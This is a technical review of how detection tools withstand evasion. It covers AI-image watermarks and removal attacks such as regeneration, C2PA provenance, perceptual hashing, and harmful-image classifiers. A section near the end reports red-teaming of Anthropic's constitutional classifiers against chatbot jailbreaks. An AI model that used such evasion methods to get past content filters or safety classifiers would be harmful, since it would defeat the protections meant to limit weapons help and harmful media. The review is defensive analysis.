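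The starting numbers influence the whole composition, so a mark in them doesn't depend only on fine detail that blur or compression would destroy. But the operator must control the generator, can't mark an existing photograph this way, and usually needs more computing time to read the mark. A third group of schemes modifies part of the generator, such as its decoder, so everything it produces carries the mark.

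### Cropped pictures

Meta embeds a watermark called Content Seal in every picture from its generator Muse Image. In July 2026 it released a preview of a tool that checks for the mark, and Meta's website said the tool could recognise the company's images even after cropping. Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*, report that Reuters tested the tool on 40 Muse Image pictures. It verified all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between about a third and a half of their original size.

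Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark should survive common edits but might not survive heavy cropping. The sample was only 40 images, so the true miss rate for such crops could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. Reuters did not report a test of authentic photographs.

In a simple model, a watermark covers the picture evenly and the detector adds up faint evidence from every pixel. If someone crops the picture to a share f of its area, the total evidence shrinks to f of its original value, but the random variation shrinks only to √f. The evidence relative to chance therefore falls to √f of its original value. After a crop to a third, a watermark that stood 4 standard deviations above chance would stand only 4 × √(1/3) ≈ 2.3 above it. That is roughly the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, so a detector using that threshold would miss about half of such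 images. The detector also has to work out which part of the original picture it has received.

Some marks survive ordinary sharing. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) describes a fake picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. The picture had spread widely on social media before fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID mark in it. This one case can't show how often the mark survives, because nobody counts the fakes that lose it.

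### Regeneration

Regeneration passes a watermarked picture through a generative model that doesn't add the watermark. The model reduces the picture to a rougher version and rebuilds it, keeping the content but generating new fine detail, so a faint watermark in the old detail tends to disappear. One pass through an autoencoder is a mild form of regeneration, and stronger forms redraw more of the picture.

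Watermarks in the starting noise often survive mild regeneration because the rebuilt picture has nearly the same composition and can still be traced back to similar noise. Cao and colleagues' MarkNull attack also weakens the statistical link between the picture and its starting noise. It uses a public generator and doesn't require access to the watermark reader or knowledge of the scheme.

Cao and colleagues tested nine watermarking schemes on 100 images each. The table gives bit accuracy, the share of hidden bits decoded correctly, for five of them. Guessing would give 50%, and all five scored above 99% before any processing.

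| Scheme | Source of the mark | After JPEG compression | After an autoencoder | After MarkNull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | Added after generation | 98.6% | 64.8% | 59.8% |
| Stable Signature | Modified decoder | 79.8% | 62.7% | 49.1% |
| VINE | Modified model | 99.7% | 96.7% | 64.9% |
| PRC | Starting noise | 95.8% | 84.5% | 51.2% |
| Gaussian Shading | Starting noise | 99.9% | 98.6% | 41.6% |

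MarkNull reduced the average accuracy to 53.1% across the eight schemes that carry a string of bits. The ninth scheme, Tree-Ring, hides a pattern instead. At a 1% false-positive rate, it still detected 43% of the images, down from 100%.

The average slightly overstates the attack's success because low accuracies, such as Gaussian Shading's 41.6%, offset higher ones, such as VINE's. Cao and colleagues note, in discussing an older attack on video watermarks, that an accuracy far below 50% means the attack has reversed the bits, so the operator can recover the message by flipping them back. This may partly apply to Gaussian Shading, whose accuracy would become 58.4% if the bits were flipped. Cao and colleagues did not report detection rates for the eight schemes. If VINE's string had 100 bits and the errors were independent, an accuracy of 65% would still be enough to detect the watermark in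 most of the images.

Most of the test images came from a version of Stable Diffusion closely related to the public one that MarkNull used, and the theoretical argument for the attack depends on such a similarity. The test on SynthID-Image was more independent. Cao and colleagues made 20 pictures with Google's generator Imagen 3, attacked them with MarkNull, and asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether they contained the mark. Gemini detected it in none of them.

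Six of the seven older attacks in the comparison also removed the mark from all 20 images, so MarkNull's advantage was that it damaged the pictures less. The seventh, a plain autoencoder pass, removed it from none. Editing software that passes a picture through an autoencoder would therefore probably not erase SynthID by accident.

Twenty successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 86%. Gemini's answers are also not fully reliable. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) checked one image three times and got contradictory answers. In July, Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Gemini seemed to mix up results for different files in the same chat. But these errors are unlikely to explain the whole result, because Gemini still recognised all 20 images after the autoencoder pass.

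Cao and colleagues say the attack causes no perceptible degradation, but they base this largely on automatic measures. A milder version that also defeated SynthID-Image on every picture had a PSNR of about 25 decibels, which corresponds to a typical difference of 14 brightness levels per pixel, compared with two in the first attack on JPEG forensics. However, regeneration can redraw the texture of grass or hair without making it look wrong, and people who see a fake online seldom have the original to compare it with.

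### Watermarks that survive most regeneration

Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, add a fixed pattern A to the starting noise η of every image:

η′ = √(1 − α) · η + √α · A.

The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so the mixture has about the same spread as ordinary noise. With α = 0.5, the setting for the main tests, the pattern and the fresh noise contribute equally. A small neural network learns to recognise images generated from such a mixture, so detection doesn't require running the generator backwards. Its training included ordinary edits but none of the removal attacks in the test.

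The table compares detection rates for SERUM and four other schemes, all at a 1% false-positive rate. The first column of results averages unedited images and eight kinds of ordinary edit, including the crop.

| Scheme | Ordinary conditions, average | Crop that keeps 75% of the picture | Seven removal settings, average | Worst removal setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMark | 59% | 100% | 12% | 0.7% |
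| Stable Signature | 91% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| RingID | 88% | 5.5% | 65% | 25% |
| GaussMarker | 98% | 89% | 58% | 10% |
| SERUM | 99.8% | 99.5% | 91% | 58% |

Stable Signature withstood most ordinary edits but not a deliberate attack. After regeneration, its detector flagged marked images about as often as unmarked ones. RingID did much better against regeneration but failed after a mild crop that left three-quarters of the picture, so resistance to an advanced attack evidently does not guarantee resistance to a simple edit.

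SERUM performed worst against an attack that uses a video generator to continue the scene. A similar attack had by far the worst image quality in Cao and colleagues' comparison, so some of the successful attacks on SERUM may change the picture too much to count as laundering.

The results for ordinary edits are somewhat generous, because Kociszewski and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of edit, which an operator who receives an unknown picture can't do. SERUM also adds the same pattern to every image, so a person with many marked images might be able to estimate it. None of the seven removal settings tests this. SERUM, the strongest defence, also hasn't been tested against MarkNull, the broadest attack, because Kociszewski and colleagues didn't use MarkNull and Cao and colleagues didn't include SERUM among their nine schemes. Another attack, in *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative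 Image Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking* (Aistov, Abud and colleagues, 2026), substantially weakened several of six schemes but not Gaussian Shading, which MarkNull had defeated.

### A proof and its assumptions

Tests can only cover attacks that somebody has thought of, whereas Lee and Chang prove a limit on a whole class of attacks. An evader who knows that a scheme relies on the signs of the starting numbers can try to push each number just across zero, which takes a much smaller change than flipping the signs with random noise. An earlier defence prevented this by applying a secret rotation to the grid, so the evader no longer knew which direction to push.

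Lee and Chang show that this defence fails once people can query the reader. With a large batch of queries, an evader can work out the secret rotation, and because the operator uses the same one for every image, they need to do so only once. Lee and Chang's own scheme adds a second rotation that is new for each image. If an evader may change the starting numbers by a total of at most σ, then

P(the evader removes the mark) ≤ P(random noise of size √2 · σ removes the mark) + ε,

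where ε is negligibly small. A clever evader therefore does no better than someone who adds random noise about 1.4 times as strong. The factor probably arises because the new rotation applies to only half of the numbers. An evader can spend the whole budget σ on that half, whereas random noise of size √2 · σ spreads over both halves and puts only σ into each.

The guarantee holds only if the evader submits all their queries to the watermark reader together, before they receive the picture they want to launder. They can't use one answer to choose the next query, or check successive versions of the target picture. Lee and Chang defend this assumption by arguing that services limit queries per account, while an evader can spread a batch over many accounts. But somebody with a single picture and a public checking page may need only a few tries.

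The proof also compares the evader only with random noise, so it does not guarantee that the mark will survive. If regeneration changes the starting numbers so much that equally strong noise would erase the mark, the inequality still holds but offers no protection. Lee and Chang partly address this gap with experiments on two versions of Stable Diffusion, in which their scheme withstood common processing and the targeted attacks they tried.

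### Looking for signs of removal

An operator who can't prevent watermark removal might still be able to detect it. Cao and colleagues ran suspect images backwards through the generator, rebuilt them and measured the visible difference. Images attacked with MarkNull generally changed more than untouched marked images. For one watermarking scheme, the test detected over 90% of attacked images with few false alarms. For others, the results for attacked and untouched images overlapped, especially with a faster version of the attack.

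This test would probably flag many authentic photographs too, because it treats a large rebuilding error as a sign of removal, while detectors such as AEROBLADE treat a large error as a sign that a picture is an authentic photograph. Cao and colleagues' comparison could not reveal this problem because it included only generated images. The test is better suited to a picture that investigators already know came from a particular generator.

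### Apparently real pictures with a positive result

On 7 October 2026, Google opened a website where anyone can check media for SynthID. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presents it as a way to recognise content from Google and its industry partners. Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, warned the same day that the detector could not catch every AI fake. However, the first widely reported problem was that it flagged media that was not AI-generated.

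Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, published an investigation of five images that politicians had shared. Google's tool had described all five as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

The watermark reader may have found a mark that wasn't there. The formula for matching bits assumes that each bit read from an unmarked picture behaves like a coin toss, but a neural network's output may not. Some of the pictures may also have contained a mark. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a positive result means that Google's AI created or edited all or part of an image. Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) notes that some photo applications apply AI touch-ups automatically. A politician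 could therefore honestly deny using AI even though the reader correctly found a mark.

In either case, people would be wrong to take the verdict to mean that the scene is fake. Five cases are also too few to estimate a false-positive rate, which would require a large collection of photographs known to be unmarked.

### Signed records of origin

Detecting a watermark may not reveal who made a picture or what they changed. C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a standard for attaching this information to the file. A camera, generator or editing program writes a manifest, a record that can state how the picture was made and where someone edited it. The manifest includes a cryptographic hash, a code that changes completely if anyone alters the picture even slightly. The camera or program then signs the manifest with a secret key.

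To check a picture, a validator recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It also checks the signature and whether the signer is on a list of trusted parties. If these checks pass, the picture and the claims about it have not changed since they were signed. The claims may still be false, since the signer could have lied.

Anyone can delete a C2PA record, a screenshot doesn't copy it, and many platforms strip it from uploads. If a platform keeps the record but re-encodes the picture, the hash in the record no longer matches the picture. Erasing a C2PA record takes less skill than erasing a good watermark, but forging a valid record is harder because the forger needs a trusted key.

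Young and colleagues studied how to combine manifests with watermarks. An operator can keep a copy of a picture's manifest on a server and hide a watermark in the picture that points to it. They also considered fingerprints, which are perceptual hashes. They listed 60 possible combinations of results from the three methods and found that 20 gave high confidence in a picture's recorded origin. In all 20, either the picture carries a valid manifest or its watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the picture.

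This does not mean that a third of pictures can be authenticated with high confidence, because the 60 combinations are not equally common. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable record until more companies adopt C2PA. The second situation also helps only if the picture is unchanged. If a platform has re-encoded it, the watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the hash will not match. If a platform had re-encoded the fake picture of McConnell, it would fall outside the high-confidence group for the same reason, even though its watermark was useful to fact-checkers.

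Young and colleagues suggest that public tools should show only high-confidence results and that investigators should have access to the rest. They also recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its watermark reader to the public, because people trying to evade detection could use the results to improve their attacks. Microsoft helped found C2PA and has an interest in its adoption, but the report openly describes the standard's limits. Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers, such as states, to defeat all three methods.

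The report pays particular attention to reversal attacks, which can work without breaking any of the technology. Someone can use an AI tool to make a trivial change to an authentic photograph, and the tool will accurately record that AI edited it. If a website reduces this record to a label such as "AI-generated", the label discredits a real event. Young and colleagues propose showing the original picture and the edited area so that viewers can judge whether the change matters.

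Someone who steals a signing key from a camera can sign an AI image as a photograph, and a validator will accept it until the list of trusted signers changes. Keys on phones and cameras are harder to protect than keys in a data centre, so recent versions of C2PA let a certificate include information about how secure the signing device is. Developers of validators still have to decide how to explain that difference to people who only want to know whether a picture is real.

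## Filters for harmful content after small alterations

A filter that responds to what makes content harmful should be harder to evade through alterations than a detector of AI origin. An evader can remove the traces a generator leaves, but someone who wants to spread a violent picture or get instructions for a weapon has to keep the harmful part. How much harder the filter is to evade depends on how closely its score follows the meaning of the content.

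### How perceptual hashing works

Platforms often first check whether an upload copies content already known to be harmful. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, explains that perceptual hashes suit this task because they also find very similar pictures, whereas cryptographic hashes identify only exact copies. Facebook, Reddit and other platforms use Microsoft's perceptual hash, PhotoDNA, to find known images of child sexual abuse, according to *CaseLinker* (2026).

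*MONET* (2026), which presents a large collection of images for training generators, explains a common perceptual hash called pHash. pHash converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and splits it into frequencies, much as JPEG does. It keeps the 64 coefficients for the broadest patterns of light and dark and records whether each is above or below their median, which produces a 64-bit code.

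Meta's PDQ works similarly but produces 256 bits. NeuralHash, which Apple designed to check photos on people's own devices, uses a neural network instead. The network converts the picture into 128 numbers, which a further calculation reduces to 96 bits (*Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, 2022).

pHash and PDQ ignore the fine detail that many AI-image detectors rely on, so compression that erases a generator's trace hardly affects them. But they don't measure meaning either. *MONET* shows unrelated pictures whose 64-bit hashes differ by a single bit, such as small objects on a plain background. If every bit were an independent coin toss, the chance of two hashes being that close would be 65/2⁶⁴, or less than one in 10¹⁷. pHash evidently responds to the layout of a picture, whatever the picture shows.

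### Missed copies and false matches

A matcher compares two hashes h and h′ by counting the positions where their bits differ, known as the Hamming distance D(h, h′). It reports a match if D(h, h′) ≤ t, where t is a threshold the operator chooses.

In an invented example with eight-bit hashes, a listed picture has the hash 10110010, and four altered copies have the hashes 10110010, 10110110, 10010110 and 00010110. Their distances from the listed picture are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The last column below assumes that unrelated pictures have random hashes.

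| Largest distance allowed | Altered copies caught, of 4 | Unrelated pictures that match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/256 = 0.4% |
| 1 | 2 | 9/256 = 3.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 37/256 = 14.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 93/256 = 36.3% |

Catching all four copies would mean also matching more than a third of unrelated pictures. Longer hashes make this trade-off much easier, but long lists make it harder. If a list has N entries and an unrelated picture matches each entry with average probability p, that picture produces Np false matches on average.

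Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, apply this formula to a system with ten million entries. With p = 10⁻⁷, every innocent upload would produce one false match on average. To keep the chance of a false match below 1%, p would have to be at most 10⁻⁹. In their tests, pHash couldn't get p even as low as 10⁻⁸, because unrelated pictures had identical hashes more often than that. The test was demanding because the product catalogue it used contained many similar photographs.

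In 2021, the computer-vision company Roboflow searched 1.43 million images from the public collection ImageNet and found two pairs of different pictures with identical NeuralHashes, out of about a trillion possible pairs. At the same rate, a list of ten million pictures would produce a false match for about one innocent upload in 50,000, though two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. This figure isn't directly comparable to Apple's promised chance of less than one in a trillion per year, which was for wrongly flagging an account rather than for a false match on a single upload.

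### Altered copies

Perceptual hashes tolerate ordinary compression well. Steinebach (*Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, 2024) found PhotoDNA resilient to compression but less resilient to another common kind of edit. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 21 image-matching methods on a list of 98,985 pictures, and all 21 methods recognised nearly every copy that had only been compressed, resized or changed in colour or brightness.

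At a false-match rate of 10⁻⁷ per comparison, PDQ recognised 49.5% of altered copies across all the edits in the benchmark, and the best method recognised 75.5%. These averages depend on how many edits of each kind the benchmark included, so they aren't estimates of the share of re-uploads a platform would miss.

Hashes do worse against changes computed to defeat them. Using full knowledge of each method, Kazempourradi and colleagues made every neural-network method they attacked miss all the test images, with changes too small to see. PDQ missed between 22% and 97% of the images, depending on how much change they allowed. However, changes computed against three neural networks did not work on PDQ at all, so an evader who doesn't know which hash a platform uses may have much less success.

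Published conclusions about the security of these filters vary with the kind of attacker assumed. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports some robustness in PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash, which it attributes partly to random variation in how they generate hashes. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) finds that neural-network hashes are generally more robust to attack than classifiers. Neither finding rules out success by an attacker who knows the whole system.

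The opposite attack alters an innocent picture so that it matches a listed one, which could get an innocent person flagged. Using barely visible changes, Kazempourradi and colleagues succeeded with 60% of pictures against one of the best methods for recognising altered copies and 87% against another. Against PDQ, they succeeded with only 6%, even with much larger changes. The methods that were better at recognising altered copies were therefore easier to deceive in this way.

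Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, tried to protect eight neural-network hashes, including NeuralHash, without retraining them. Their matcher adds random noise to both pictures, repeats the comparison many times and takes the majority result. Before publishing a picture, the publisher also alters it slightly to move it further from the matching threshold.

| Protection, average of eight hashes | Evasion with full knowledge | Evasion with limited knowledge |
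|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Majority verdict only | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Majority verdict and change before publication | 11.8% | 1.3% |

The last row is of little use for abuse images, because the people who first circulate them won't prepare them for a matcher. A platform could still use the majority verdict, but that alone barely helped against attackers with limited knowledge.

The majority verdict also provides a guarantee. If at least a share p of the noisy comparisons match, where p is above one half, no change to the uploaded picture smaller than

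R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can reverse the verdict. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence, but it covers far smaller changes than those in the attack tests.

Full protection also made some hashes miss more copies with ordinary edits. NeuralHash's miss rate rose from zero to 7.7%, and another hash's rose from 0.5% to 23.6%. A third hash, C-PDQ, resisted every attack once protected, but it matched every pair of unrelated pictures both with and without protection. Without C-PDQ, the average evasion rate against full protection would be 13.5% for attackers with full knowledge.

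### Pictures that are on no list

*CaseLinker* says hash systems have a fundamental limit, which is that they cannot detect unlisted material. A generator starts from new random numbers each time, so the picture it makes usually has no close match on the list, however harmful it is. Once someone finds and lists the picture, the matcher can recognise later copies.

The list can also contain mistakes. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* points out that people have to trust databases that may be hard to scrutinise. If someone adds an innocent picture by mistake, even a perfectly accurate matcher will flag every copy of it.

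### Classifiers for sexual and violent images

A classifier can flag a new picture, but only if it has learned what makes such pictures harmful. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, collected 10,146 authentic and AI-generated pictures in 11 categories, including sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm. They tested five conventional classifiers and three vision-language models, and measured accuracy with the F1 score:

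F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of harmful pictures a classifier flagged, FP the number of harmless ones it flagged, and FN the number of harmful ones it missed. A perfect classifier scores 1. These are the scores in the sexual category:

| Classifier | Authentic pictures | AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, a vision-language model | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Stable Diffusion's built-in filter | 0.83 | 0.73 |
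| InstructBLIP, a vision-language model | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| NSFW_Detector, trained on authentic pictures | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| MultiHeaded, trained on AI-generated pictures | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| LLaVA, a vision-language model | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| NudeNet, trained on authentic pictures | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Classifiers trained only on real pictures did worse on generated ones, and the classifier trained only on generated pictures did worse on real ones. This suggests that the classifiers respond to more than what a picture shows. Qu and colleagues traced part of the difference to artistic style and to grids of several small images, both of which are common in AI-generated pictures.

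Results also varied by category, with average F1 scores close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking pictures but below 0.5 for hate, harassment and self-harm. In the hate category, GPT-4V missed 14% of the harmful pictures and wrongly flagged 43% of the harmless ones. Another classifier, Q16, missed 31% and wrongly flagged 17%.

People also disagree about such pictures. The three annotators' agreement was 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Some of a classifier's measured error may therefore come from disputed labels. This is much less of a problem when classifying whether a generator made the whole picture.

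*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares three safety classifiers with human labels on 400 generated images. The best, Moderation API, matched the human labels on 89.2% of images, while Stable Diffusion's filter matched them on only 59.0%. Qu and colleagues found that this filter covers only sexual content, so it may not have been built to recognise some of the harmful images.

### Altered pictures and safety classifiers

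Qu and colleagues also altered pictures that the classifiers had judged correctly. With faint random noise added, the classifiers still judged 95–100% of the pictures correctly. The researchers also tried changes of the same maximum size that were computed to fool a particular classifier. Under the most effective of these attacks, the five conventional classifiers judged at most 0.3% of the pictures correctly, and two vision-language models judged 16–47% correctly. People would have seen almost the same picture each time, so the classifiers must have relied on something besides its meaning.

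These attacks required access to the classifier's internal workings, which an ordinary user of a commercial service doesn't have. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, instead applied seven simple edits chosen without any knowledge of the services they tested. Three have a fixed effect, and four are adjustable. The table lists the fixed edits from least to most effective and shows how often each changed a verdict from harmful to harmless.

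| Service | Pictures | Flagged before editing | Verdicts changed by a fixed edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud SafeSearch | Pornographic | 985 of 1,000 | 0.8–6.3% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Pornographic | 912 of 1,000 | 1.3–8.1% |
| Amazon Rekognition | Pornographic | 962 of 1,000 | 1.8–44% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Sexual, violent and self-harm categories of *UnsafeBench* | 704 of 3,010 | 16–35% |
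| OpenAI omni-moderation | Memes | 1,337 of 11,605 | 14–21% |

On pornography, the Google and OpenAI services kept at least 92% of their verdicts after each fixed edit, which supports the expectation that clearly harmful content is hard to disguise by editing. OpenAI's service was much less stable on the other two collections. Many of those pictures may have scored only just above its threshold, so a small drop in score changed the verdict. Within *UnsafeBench*, its verdicts changed most often on self-harm and least often on violence.

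The adjustable edits changed more verdicts. With a limit on how far an edited picture could differ from the original, one of these edits changed 46% of Amazon's verdicts, 32% of Google's and 30% of OpenAI's. Without a limit, the adjustable edits eventually changed 86–100% of OpenAI's verdicts on pornography. That last result is weak evidence that editing can get harmful pictures past a filter, because a strong enough edit leaves nothing harmful visible, and a filter should then let the picture pass.

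Alecci and colleagues measured similarity with a program and did not ask people whether the edited pictures were still harmful. They also counted only verdicts that changed from harmful to harmless, so the experiment can't show whether the same edits cause false alarms. The meme results are also hard to interpret. The collection is meant to test for hateful memes, but OpenAI's service doesn't check images for hate, so it must have flagged them for something else.

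Training can make a classifier more stable against small alterations. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language model LLaVA on their pictures, many of them AI-generated. Under the most effective of their attacks, the fine-tuned model judged 88–93% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 46–47% for the original. The fine-tuned model's average F1 score on five other collections was 0.836, about the same as GPT-4V's 0.830. The attacks were of the same kinds as before, so a new attack designed for the fine-tuned model might be more effective.

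### Classifiers on chatbots

AI companies also use classifiers to stop chatbots from helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first such system. Its developers wrote rules about what the chatbot may discuss, used them to generate training examples, and trained one classifier for requests and another for answers. The second classifier checks each answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

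Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first system reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, which means it blocked about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The original announcement, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that the first system's robustness figures came from synthetic tests. Such tests can't show how people would adapt their attacks after a failed attempt.

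An answer can be harmless or harmful depending on the question, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced two classifiers with one that scores the whole exchange. They offered testers rewards for finding a single approach that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. They counted an attack as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the questions and each of those answers scored at least half as high for harmful detail as one from a model without safeguards.

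| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | All traffic refused | Computing cost compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks per attempt, but testers found only one such attack in 198,000 attempts. At the rate for separate classifiers, they would have found 3.7 on average in the same number of attempts. If discoveries were independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time at that rate, and about 48% of the time at the two-stage system's rate. The figures therefore give some evidence that the final system is more secure than separate classifiers, but almost none that it is more secure than the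 two-stage system.

The saving in cost is much clearer. In the last two systems, a cheap first stage checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange and the first sends on a share r, the average cost is

c₁ + r · c₂.

In the two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. The system therefore averaged about 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on every exchange (33% + 10%). The final system's first stage is a probe, a simple classifier that uses numbers the chatbot has already computed while writing its answer, so it needs almost no extra compute. The probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, which reduced the average to about 5.5%, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. Anthropic puts the final system's total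 extra compute at about 1%.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning in December 2025. Anthropic describes the refused requests as harmless, but Cunningham and colleagues counted every refusal, so the false-refusal rate could be lower.

Besides the paid testers, the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI tested various versions of the system. Determined testers have bypassed several versions of these classifiers. In about 1,700 hours of testing, however, nobody found a single approach that got the final system to answer all eight questions in sufficient detail.

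Getting past these classifiers can also make the chatbot's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other, where random guessing among the four options would score 25%. Someone seeking technical instructions may therefore get past the classifier but receive an unreliable answer. However, because the two attacks differed so much in their effect, the researchers expected that people could find others that preserve more of the model's ability.

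## Detectors and evaders compared across the cases

In most of the eight cases, post-processing the content to evade detection took little skill and did little visible damage. The table gives one measured loss for each case, but the losses are not directly comparable because the experiments used different measures and attacks of different strength.

| Case | Evidence the detector uses | What removes it | Evader's skill and cost | Damage to the content | Measured loss | Did retraining restore accuracy? |
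|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited photographs | Patterns left by JPEG and resizing | Added noise, irregular resizing | Specialist method, cheap to run | Small pixel changes | Resized pictures caught: most → 10–20% | For a time, until better attacks appeared |
| AI images, ordinary edits | Generator's fine traces | Blur, noise, recompression | Almost none | Slightly softer picture | Caught: 90–98% → 11–36% | Partly, with more false alarms |
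| AI images, computed changes | Features learned from examples | Adversarial perturbation | Expert with similar detectors | Barely visible | AUC: 0.98 → 0.04 | Partly, to an AUC of 0.69–0.76 |
| AI video | Fine detail, changes between frames | Repeated re-encoding | None | Lost detail | AUC: 0.93 → about 0.5 | Largely, for single known platforms |
| Synthetic speech | Vocoder errors, pauses | Re-recording | No skill, but slow | Muffled sound | Caught: 91% → 55% | Partly, to 68% |
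| AI text | Word choice, predictability | Humanizer | No skill, a paid tool | Changed facts, worse prose | Caught: 97% → 2–3% | Little gain at an equal false-positive rate |
| Image watermarks | Hidden bits or patterns | Regeneration | Some skill, a public generator | Redrawn fine detail | Bits read correctly: 53%, close to guessing | A new design resisted most attacks |
| Harmful pictures | What the picture shows, in part | Simple edits | Almost none | Strong edits hide the harmful part too | Verdicts changed: 1–8% at two services, up to 44% at a third | Mostly, against familiar kinds of attack |

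The losses for resized photographs come from Kirchner and Böhme, those for ordinary edits to AI images from Succinct Labs, and those for computed changes from Mavali and colleagues. The losses for video come from Liu, Luan and colleagues, those for speech from Müller and colleagues, and those for text from Karr and colleagues. Cao and colleagues measured the loss for watermarks, and Alecci and colleagues used pornography to measure it for harmful pictures.

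### What the evader can afford to lose

The cases differ most in whether the evader needs the features that the detector relies on. Someone spreading a fake photograph doesn't need the periodic pattern that upsampling left in it, so they lose nothing by erasing it. Text detectors rely on the words themselves, and a humanizer that replaces enough of them tends to change facts as well. Someone who wants weapon instructions can change even less, because they need the content that the filter detects. But this protection works only if the filter responds to meaning, and faint perturbations defeated the conventional classifiers of harmful images in Qu and colleagues' tests.

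The evader's skill is a poor predictor of how much detection declines. Anyone can repost a video, re-record a voice or paste an essay into a humanizer, and each of these greatly reduced detection in at least one experiment. Expertise mainly makes the changes harder to notice and more reliable. On average, the tools that Li and colleagues built from web advice worked on only 3–23% of images, depending on the detector.

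Retraining helped most when the operator could reproduce the processing in advance, as Montibeller and colleagues did for individual video platforms. Varied processing is harder to train for. After Gushchin and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on their collection of 1.43 million images from 42 generators, the best one had an AUC of only 0.752 on a difficult set of processed images.

Some of the evidence detectors rely on survives processing fairly well. *Look Closer* (2026) presents a detector that examines small patches of an image. Its score fell from 93.4% to about 87% after either blurring or shrinking to half size. The colour-statistics classifiers in *Chroma Clues* (2026) withstood much ordinary processing, but not strong blur, strong JPEG compression or any level of AI-based compression. Fine pixel traces are more fragile. *Structured Local Differential Modeling for AI-Generated Image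 Detection* (2026) compares several lightweight detectors that rely on these traces, none trained on processed images. All of them did worse after processing, especially JPEG compression and blur.

### A game with a limited budget

Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, describe the contest as a game. An analyst receives a sequence of symbols, such as pixel values, and decides whether it came from an authentic source X or another source Y. The evader alters a sequence from Y to resemble one from X, changing each symbol by no more than L on average. The analyst tries to let through as few altered sequences as possible while keeping false positives below a set limit.

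In the basic version, both players know how often each source produces each symbol. The analyst may use only the frequencies of the symbols in a sequence, not their order. For long sequences, the analyst's best rule, whatever the evader does, is to accept a sequence as authentic if its frequencies are close enough to those of X, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The evader's best reply is to move the sequence's frequencies as close to X's as the budget allows.

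The outcome depends on the earth mover distance between the two sources. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work it takes to reshape one pile into the other:

EMD = min Σ S(i, j) · d(i, j).

Here S(i, j) is the share of symbols that the evader changes from i to j, and d(i, j) is the size of that change. Barni and Tondi call the result the security margin. The analyst can make both kinds of error as rare as they like by examining a long enough sequence, but only if L is smaller than the margin.

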